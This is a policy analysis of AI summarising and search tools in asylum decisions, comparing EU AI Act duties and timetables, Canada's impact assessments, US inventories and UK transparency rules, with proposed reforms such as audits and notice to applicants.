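The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile here. A program that files documents qualifies as preparatory only if it omits nothing and does not rank them by importance. A summariser always omits something and has to select the facts that matter. The Commission also treats tools that prioritise the issues in a live case as high-risk. Under the AI Act's preamble, preparatory work should have a "very low" possible impact on the later assessment. The Home Office's specialists failed 22 per cent of live summaries,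 and a provider with that record would struggle to show that its tool's possible impact was very low.

Software that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements can be exempt, but not if it labels those differences as credibility concerns. Yet a caseworker who sees Ibrahim's two arrest dates highlighted might be just as suspicious without the label.

The draft's closest example to the policy search tool is a program that gives officials references to laws and internal guidelines, which may be exempt because it does not analyse the individual case. A caseworker who asks the tool whether police detain students for leafleting is also asking for general information. But if the caseworker pastes in Ibrahim's transcript and asks whether it fits the country information, the tool is helping to test his evidence, which is a high-risk use.

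The provider's instructions, contracts and publicity help establish a tool's intended use. The European Commission warns that a general-purpose tool will count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service would not help if the publicity showed officials using the tool to check an applicant's story. A search tool that writes its own answers is harder to classify than one that only returns references, because a caseworker may rely on a sentence such as "detention does not occur".

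The translation tool has the clearest exemption, since the draft names transcription and translation as preparatory. But a translation error can do more damage than a summarising error, because a caseworker who doesn't speak Ibrahim's language cannot detect the error by reading the translated transcript. The Commission accepts elsewhere in the draft that a complaint about interpretation can affect the fairness of the procedure. The Commission's approach is easier to apply than a separate risk assessment for each tool, but it classifies tools more by the task they perform than by the harm their mistakes can cause.

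### What the authority would have to be told

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk tool to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For a high-risk summariser, useful instructions would include how often it omits important facts and whether it does so more often in interviews interpreted from Tigrinya.

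Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", any technical features that help to explain the system's output. This information goes to the authority, not to Ibrahim. Article 13 does not require a model that people can read directly, and the Act's use of "where applicable" leaves room for systems such as GPT-4o.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the tool effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript would help a provider meet this duty.

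Two people must normally separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for migration, border control and asylum if they consider a second check disproportionate.

### Notice and explanation for the applicant

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight of the system to people with suitable training and authority. The deployer must also keep the system logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months. An asylum appeal can easily take longer than that, so an authority that deletes the logs after six months could destroy evidence the judge needs.

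The same article requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Police and other law enforcement bodies follow separate rules, but migration authorities have no general exception. The migration authority would have to tell Ibrahim about a high-risk summariser even if a caseworker read the whole transcript.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must seriously affect the person in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even when an official takes the decision.

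Ibrahim might be told that the caseworker read an AI summary before the transcript and refused the claim because of the two dates. The authority would not have to explain why the model left out the calendar, but he would know enough to ask for the summary and correct it. EU or national law can restrict the AI Act's right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same explanation. The cousin might therefore have to rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* if a score had effectively decided her application.

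Articles 26 and 86 do not cover exempt tools, so if the authority successfully classifies its summariser as preparatory, it owes Ibrahim no notice or explanation under these articles. The authority makes this classification itself, and it also relieves the authority of the technical duties. Without notice, Ibrahim is less likely to learn of the tool and challenge the classification.

### The postponed timetable

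The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the Act, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification and high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including migration |
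| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for public authorities' existing systems that have not changed significantly |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI components of large EU databases, such as the visa and asylum fingerprint systems, that were in use before 2 August 2027 |

An authority that introduced a high-risk tool on 1 November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply, provided it never significantly changed the tool's design. A new tool introduced two months later would have to comply at once. This gives authorities a reason to introduce tools early and then avoid improving them.

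The European Union also decided that the date the first unit went on the market counts for every later unit of the same type and model. A supplier that sold a tool to one country in 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to another in 2028, and the second country would get the same extra time. Suppliers of language-model tools often replace the underlying model, and the duties could begin sooner for these tools if a replacement counts as a significant design change.

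### Whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027

The right to explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide written before the postponement, gives the same date. But the right covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 determines which listed systems are high-risk, and it does not apply to those systems until 2 December 2027.

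Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date "only if, as from that date", the systems' design changes significantly. "Operators" includes the authorities that use the systems. Ibrahim's lawyer therefore could not succeed by arguing that Annex III already lists help with asylum applications and is not part of the postponed chapter.

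Any tool that contributes to a refusal in March 2027 is already in service, so this rule covers it, and its design cannot yet have changed "as from" December 2027. The large EU databases have a separate, later deadline. Article 86 therefore gives applicants no practical right to an explanation before 2 December 2027, and for many existing tools they may have to wait until 2030.

### The case for waiting

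The best argument for the delay is that authorities did not yet have the means to comply. A high-risk system that meets official European standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that those standards cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, adds that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise some systems.

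Without standards, an asylum authority might pay for tests and documents that it later had to redo. The European Union cited higher costs as a reason for the postponement. The European Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

These are good reasons to postpone Articles 13 and 14, which depend on technical tests and design. The EU also postponed the duty to notify applicants, but the reasons are much weaker there, because an authority doesn't need a European standard to write "we used software to summarise your interview".

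Governments can also argue that applicants have other protections in the meantime. The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation already applies as part of the reformed asylum system. It gives most asylum seekers a personal interview and a chance to correct the record of it, requires written reasons for a refusal, and lets them challenge the refusal in court. Their lawyers can normally see the information in the file on which the authority based its decision. The GDPR still applies, and the European Commission stresses that the AI Act's duties are additional to asylum law.

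If the refusal letter mentions the conflicting dates, these guarantees may well be enough to correct the mistake about the calendar. They help less if the summary left out the details he gave and the letter therefore simply calls his account vague. His lawyer could look for the summary in the file, but the authority may treat it as a working aid and keep it elsewhere. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the legislation, describes existing law as "insufficient" for the particular problems of AI.

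Until the high-risk duties begin, the Act does require authorities to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union weakened this duty in the same regulation, so authorities no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently. A caseworker may therefore receive some training on the summariser, but Ibrahim has no right under the Act to learn that it exists.

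## Impact assessments, registers, audits and inspections

Ibrahim's rights to information help him only if he suspects that a tool was involved and asks about it. Some governments also require departments to act without a request, by writing an impact assessment (a documented review of a system's effects on people) or listing the system in a register. Auditors and inspectors can then check whether the system works as the department described.

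### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the most detailed procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any tool that makes, or helps make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights or interests. Before a department starts using the tool, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

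The assessment is an online form. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains how it works. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw score R of at most 169. Answers to 41 questions about safeguards add up to a score M of at most 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, which means 62 or more, gets a 15 per cent reduction:

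final score = R if M < 62, or 0.85 × R if M ≥ 62.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The main duties listed below for each level come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
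| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

At the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it has to give each refused person a plain-language explanation of the system's role and how to challenge the decision. This higher-level requirement is closer to what Ibrahim needs than most rules elsewhere.

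The reduction for safeguards can lower a tool's level. A tool with a raw score of 95 is at 56 per cent, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. At that level, the tool no longer needs a human decision-maker or the approval of the department's head.

The weights also favour lower levels for tools that affect refugees. Questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, so a tool that scored all of these points and no others would reach only 36 per cent, which is Level II. A real asylum tool would score more points for handling personal data. But under the instructions, officials who don't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never looked for a risk can therefore score lower than one that found it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would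 be safer, because departments would then have a reason to investigate them.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is part of the government, oversees compliance. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows, but the directive gives applicants no way to start that process. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides, and confirm in a signed summary that they comply. It also proposed that officials approve their assessments as well as review and update them, which the current guidance requires.

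### What an immigration assessment contains

Canada's immigration department had published seven impact assessments by September 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question. All seven were at Level II, including one for privately sponsored refugees from abroad. The department reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive, and that it had a perfect score on questions about the directive in the government's latest management review.

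IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for the tool that sorts visitor visa applications comes with an outside review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The council wrote the review in 2018, before the directive existed and more than three years before the department extended the method to all overseas applications. According to the published record, the review does not cover everything in the directive.

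IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a tool that approves the eligibility of routine work permit applications. The department entered "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" in the field for the respondent's name and "N/A" for the job title. An assessment is supposed to identify someone who is accountable for the system. The current form is better because it includes a field for the name of the senior official responsible.

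The government has a reasonable explanation for the moderate scores. IRCC's *Automation to help process privately sponsored refugee applications* (2022) stressed that the department's tools approve routine cases, while officers make every refusal. The department wanted to process these applications faster, using rules it had checked for bias. A mistaken approval of a sponsor's paperwork is unlikely to send anyone back to danger.

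The cousin would learn from the assessment that the tool exists, what it does and how the department rated it, but not which stream her application went into.

### Whether Canada's rules cover summaries

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that the directive applies when a system summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility, even if the officer makes the final decision. European law is unclear on this point. The directive also applies to pilots that affect real people. A Canadian version of ACS, the Home Office's summarising tool, would therefore need a published assessment before its first trial on live claims.

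The immigration department may take a narrower view. CIC News' *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy classes summarising documents and triaging applications as "everyday" AI, which it describes as "administrative tasks not part of the decision-making process". A news digest fits that description, but if staff used the label for a summary of Ibrahim's interview, they could skip an assessment that the government's guide requires.

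The department's list of tools shows a similar conflict. IRCC marks the assessment for its study permit triage as "not required" because the tool assigns files and does not recommend or make a decision. But the guide exempts triage only if it follows rules in legislation that need no judgment to apply, and officers wrote the rules for study permits. The Treasury Board could settle this by ruling on each tool on the list.

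Most refugee claimants in Canada appear before a tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada. The Board's *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI* (2026) confirms that its internal policies prohibit using AI to prepare or decide cases. The directive matters more for people who claim late, because an immigration officer, rather than the tribunal, has assessed their risk since March 2026.

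In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Each names the system, its users, its developer and its data sources, among other details. Departments use 86 per cent of the systems internally, mainly for efficiency. The paper found that the entries describe the technology but include little about staff discretion, training or uncertainty, and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". The study covered only the entries, so a department may have good training that it left out. Such a register still helps a lawyer who doesn't know what to ask for.

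Critics want these duties in legislation. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration practice, objects that no statute deals specifically with AI in immigration decisions and that independent audits are limited and often unpublished. The government consulted until July 2026 on adding impact assessments and duties about automated decisions to the Privacy Act, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026), and plans to report the findings in the winter.

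### Europe's assessment and closed register

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public authorities to assess how a high-risk tool may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the tool and how often, whom it may harm and how, and how staff will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. An authority may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, but must update any part that is out of date.

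The authority sends the result of its impact assessment to a national supervisor, which for migration tools is normally the data protection regulator. The authority does not have to publish the full assessment or give it to applicants. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can ask for the documents when they need them for their work.

Article 49 creates a register in which anyone can read the entries for most high-risk systems. A public authority's entry includes a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Entries for asylum, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Under the Act, authorities leave the assessment summary out of these entries.

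A provider that considers its summariser exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 left the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption out of the non-public register entry, but national supervisors can ask the provider for its documented assessment, which contains them. An authority that uses an exempt tool does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

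The argument for a closed register is that smugglers could use a public one to learn how border checks work. This is a good reason to hide a risk model's indicators, but not the fact that an asylum office uses AI to summarise interviews. The EU could publish each tool's name, purpose and assessment summary while keeping the indicators secret. EuroMeSCo's *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures* (2025), a policy brief, lists public registers among the Act's important loopholes and recommends independent rights assessments.

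A public authority may not use a high-risk system that its provider has failed to register. Each country decides whether public bodies can also be fined. These rules will not affect asylum claims before December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

### The US inventory

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the previous administration's rules on federal AI with a memorandum that aimed to speed up adoption and reduce paperwork. The memorandum kept extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems, assess their impact, train staff, monitor results and offer affected people human review or an appeal where appropriate. They had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements, unless the agency's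 chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

An agency could argue that summaries fall outside the words "principal basis" because the officer relied on the interview itself and used the summary only as an aid. The Canadian directive is harder to avoid because it covers any tool that assists a decision.

Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security's inventories have included a program that searches asylum applications for passages copied from other applications. An applicant can learn from the entry that the program exists, but not whether it flagged her application. A flagged application may have an innocent explanation, such as a preparer who used the same wording for several clients.

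The inventory can also reveal unfinished assessments. In January 2026 the department listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration agents, as deployed and high-impact, but the entry for ICE, the enforcement agency, indicated that the agency had not finished its impact assessment. The memorandum calls for that assessment before a system is used. Reporters could see the problem only because the department had published the entry, but publication did not stop agents from using the app.

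### Britain's transparency standard and AI Playbook

Britain relies mostly on guidance. Since 2024 government policy has required central departments to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) for tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. Each record has a short description for general readers and a longer technical part about data, risks and human oversight. The department writes the record, and a central government team reviews and publishes it. Departments can leave out information that they could withhold under freedom of information law. They are not fined for failing to publish, and an applicant cannot challenge a refusal merely because a record is missing. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025.

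The AI Playbook of February 2025 gives departments ten principles, including lawful and responsible use, meaningful human control and openness. The government argues that officials can revise guidance as the technology changes, while a statute might take years to amend. That is a fair argument for keeping technical details out of legislation, but not for leaving the duty to publish a record without legal force.

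Data protection law is stricter and requires a department to assess the effects on privacy before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, though the department doesn't have to publish the assessment. The data protection regulator, the ICO, can act if the assessment is inadequate. In March 2024 it issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office for failing to properly assess the privacy risks of a pilot that tracked migrants with GPS tags. The pilot had already ended, so the notice did little for the people who had been tagged.

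### How ACS and APS measure up

Neither ACS nor APS, the policy search tool, had an ATRS record when Open Rights Group published its investigation in October 2026. According to EIN, the Home Office has no plans to list them. It could argue that the tools fall outside the standard because they do not significantly influence decisions, but this would be hard to defend for ACS, because caseworkers read the text it writes to understand a claim, and its purpose is to help them decide faster.

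Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it did not follow the Playbook and cited the pilots as the reason. The first pilots took place in 2024, before the Playbook was published. But the department gave APS to all its caseworkers five months after publication and ACS more than a year after, which left enough time to check both tools against the Playbook's ten principles.

The department has an equality assessment for each tool. On 20 April 2026 the junior minister Mike Tapp told Parliament that officials were updating both and intended to publish them "in due course", after the full release of ACS. He could not confirm whether the department would publish the data protection assessments. Open Rights Group has since found that the department has disclosed these only in redacted form. It is sensible to update an assessment after a pilot, but if the department publishes it only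 after every caseworker has the tool, outsiders can't point out a missed risk until it may already have harmed someone.

A week later Norris, the minister responsible for asylum, said applicants were not told because the Home Office had never released details of its processes or tools to claimants, and AI had not changed this. He added that existing quality controls apply and that staff can give feedback on the tools. The comparison with older tools works for a document search tool, but older tools did not rewrite what the applicant said.

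Most of what the public knows about ACS and APS comes from repeated questions by MPs and campaigners. Two MPs tabled eleven written questions and sent two letters to ministers between March and August 2026, and campaigners obtained six freedom of information responses. They complain that the answers contradict one another about training and testing. A refused applicant, who has 14 days to appeal, would not have time to gather this information in the same way.

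### The Information Commissioner's rulings

In June 2026 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold requested material about the evaluation of the asylum pilots under two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Section 35 protects the formulation of government policy, so that officials can discuss options frankly before ministers choose, but it applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. Section 41 protects information that someone gave the department in confidence.

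The ICO was deciding only whether the Home Office had to release documents, not whether the tools work well or whether the department used them lawfully. Once ministers have taken a decision, section 35 generally stops protecting the statistics that informed it, so someone who now asked only for error rates from the pilots might succeed, unless section 41 covered those too.

The government can also use section 35 to keep an impact assessment secret. In December 2025 the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold all the data protection assessments for its Strategic Facial Matching project. Officials may well write more honestly about risks if they expect the assessment to stay private. But if it stays secret until the policy is final, nobody outside government can correct it in time to influence the policy.

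Campaigners have had more success with other tools. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) includes a redacted data protection assessment and two redacted user manuals for IPIC, the tool that recommends people for enforcement. The manuals show how staff use the tool, which is often more revealing than a department's summary of its safeguards. The ICO can demand unredacted documents when it investigates.

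### A possible inspection

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines the Home Office's work and can see files and interview staff without relying on freedom of information requests. The inspector reports to the Home Secretary, who must lay the report before Parliament but may remove material that would endanger national security or someone's safety. The department can reject the inspector's recommendations, and the inspector does not investigate individual cases for their own sake.

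An inspection of ACS and APS remains possible, but Open Rights Group found that none had taken place by October. The inspector's June report on asylum casework came too early to cover the general release of ACS. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to request an inspection. Alsherif and Deen suggest that the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, a panel of experts that advises the inspector, should review AI summaries of country information. Such a review would suit APS well because the experts could spot answers that misrepresent conditions in a country.

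A useful inspection would compare a random sample of summaries with recordings and decisions. The inspector would need people who speak the applicants' languages, because an English transcript may already contain an interpreter's mistake.

### Notice to applicants and access to outputs

Alsherif and Deen, like the barristers, object that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. The simplest reform would be to send each applicant the summary before the caseworker decides.

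The main burden is the time needed for translation and dealing with replies. If one applicant in four replied and a caseworker spent 20 minutes on each reply, replies would add an average of five minutes a claim, compared with the 23 minutes that ACS saved in the pilot. The main objection is that waiting for replies would delay decisions, although grants need not wait if only people facing refusal receive the summary.

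### An independent audit of live accuracy

Open Rights Group also calls for an independent audit of both tools in live use, with published results. The department currently chooses the test and assesses the summaries itself.

The size of the audit depends on what it is meant to measure. If about 22 per cent of summaries fail, auditors would need a random sample of about 730 to measure the rate to within three percentage points. At 90 minutes each, that would take about 1,100 hours. Measuring the rate separately for ten languages, to within five points each, would take about 2,650 summaries and 4,000 hours. That is roughly the time ACS would save on 10,000 claims, at 23 minutes each. The first audit is a small task for a national system. The second is larger, but it would show whether summaries fail more often in some languages, a form of bias that no single refusal letter can reveal.

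The Home Office can object that transcripts contain some of the most sensitive information it holds, and that an audit may be out of date once the supplier changes the model. To protect the transcripts, auditors with security clearance could work inside the department. They could also rerun the same fictional interviews whenever the model or the prompt changed.

### A specialist oversight body

In 2018 Petra Molnar and Lex Gill proposed a permanent body, independent of government, with power to oversee and review all federal use of automated decision systems in Canada. Their University of Toronto report on the immigration system, *Bots at the Gate*, also called for a freeze on new systems until existing ones met a binding standard. The Canadian government issued its directive the following year but left the Treasury Board in charge of compliance, and it has still not created the independent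 body.

A new body would need legislation, a budget and staff who understand both software and refugee law. The main objection is that it would duplicate the work of Britain's data protection regulator, equality regulator, borders inspector and tribunals. But each of these looks at only part of the problem, and none routinely measures whether asylum summaries are accurate. A small technical unit in the inspector's office might do most of the new body's work for much less money, although it could still only make recommendations.

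### Suspension or a ban

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools immediately and provide redress to the applicants they have affected. It also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers for Open Rights Group, records the group's view that cutting costs should never justify weakening basic legal protections. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) reflects the group's broader concern, arguing that governments treat migration as a technical problem and are building AI into much of the immigration system.

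In the pilots, the two tools together saved about an hour a claim. Suspending them would therefore add about 64,000 hours of work to the 64,426 decisions outstanding at the end of 2025, or the work of 39 people for a year at 1,650 hours each. This is a modest burden if the summaries are causing wrongful refusals. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the savings are real, which the figures since April do not yet support.

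The strongest objection to suspension is that caseworkers make many mistakes without AI, and some might turn to unapproved chatbots. This objection is weaker for ACS than for APS, because a caseworker without ACS still has the full transcript, while one without APS has to search long country notes by hand and may miss a passage the tool would have found. The Home Office could suspend ACS and keep APS while it tests both.

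A complete ban would rule out uses that help applicants, such as a program that checks whether a refusal letter fails to address a document. Reviewing past refusals would be expensive because the department would have to compare each summary with its transcript. It could start with people it has refused but not yet removed.

### Release in stages

A less drastic approach is to extend a tool's use only after it passes a test the department set in advance. EuroMeSCo's call for a precautionary approach and the recommendations in the Home Office's own evaluation lend some support to this.

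The department began with pilots, but it dropped an important safeguard when it expanded. Specialists checked every ACS summary in the pilot, and now they check a small sample. Under a staged plan, the department might expand the tool only if fewer than 5 per cent of summaries omitted or misstated an important fact. It would check every summary until then, and withdraw the tool if the rate later rose above the limit.

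This would delay the savings and require a comparison group of caseworkers without the tool. The main objection is that the first applicants would become test subjects in decisions that could lead to their deaths. The department could reduce that risk by running ACS first on claims that caseworkers had already decided, then on live claims with a second official who reads only the transcript. Ministers would also have to say publicly how many bad summaries they would accept, which may be why they have not set a limit.

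### One refused applicant

Suppose a caseworker reads a summary that leaves out the calendar, and the Home Office then refuses Ibrahim's claim because of his two arrest dates. The Canadian, EU and US rows are based on the assumption that he had claimed there and that an official had used a similar tool.

| Arrangement | What Ibrahim could learn | From whom | In time for an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
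| UK transparency register | Nothing about ACS or APS at present | Home Office | No, unless it publishes a record first |
| UK impact assessments | General risks, in a redacted document | Home Office, or campaigners who obtained it | Possibly, but nothing about his own summary |
| Freedom of information request | Perhaps error rates or guidance | Home Office, with a complaint to the ICO | No, because a reply can take 20 working days and he has 14 days to appeal |
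| Request for his personal data | The summary itself | Home Office | Only if he asks well before the refusal |
| Borders inspection | How often summaries fail, if the inspector examines them | Inspector's published report | Almost certainly not |
| Canada's directive | That an officer used a summary, and what part it played | Immigration department | Yes, if the department accepts that the directive applies and rates the tool above Level I, though a late claimant can seek only judicial review |
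| EU rights assessment | Nothing directly | Authority sends it to the national supervisor | No, and the duty starts only in December 2027 |
| EU register | Nothing, because the section is closed | Open only to the Commission and certain national authorities | No |
| US inventory | That the agency uses such a tool | Homeland Security website | Yes, but not whether it affected his claim |
| Proposed notice with the summary | That the calendar is missing | Caseworker, before the decision | Yes, and he might not need to appeal |
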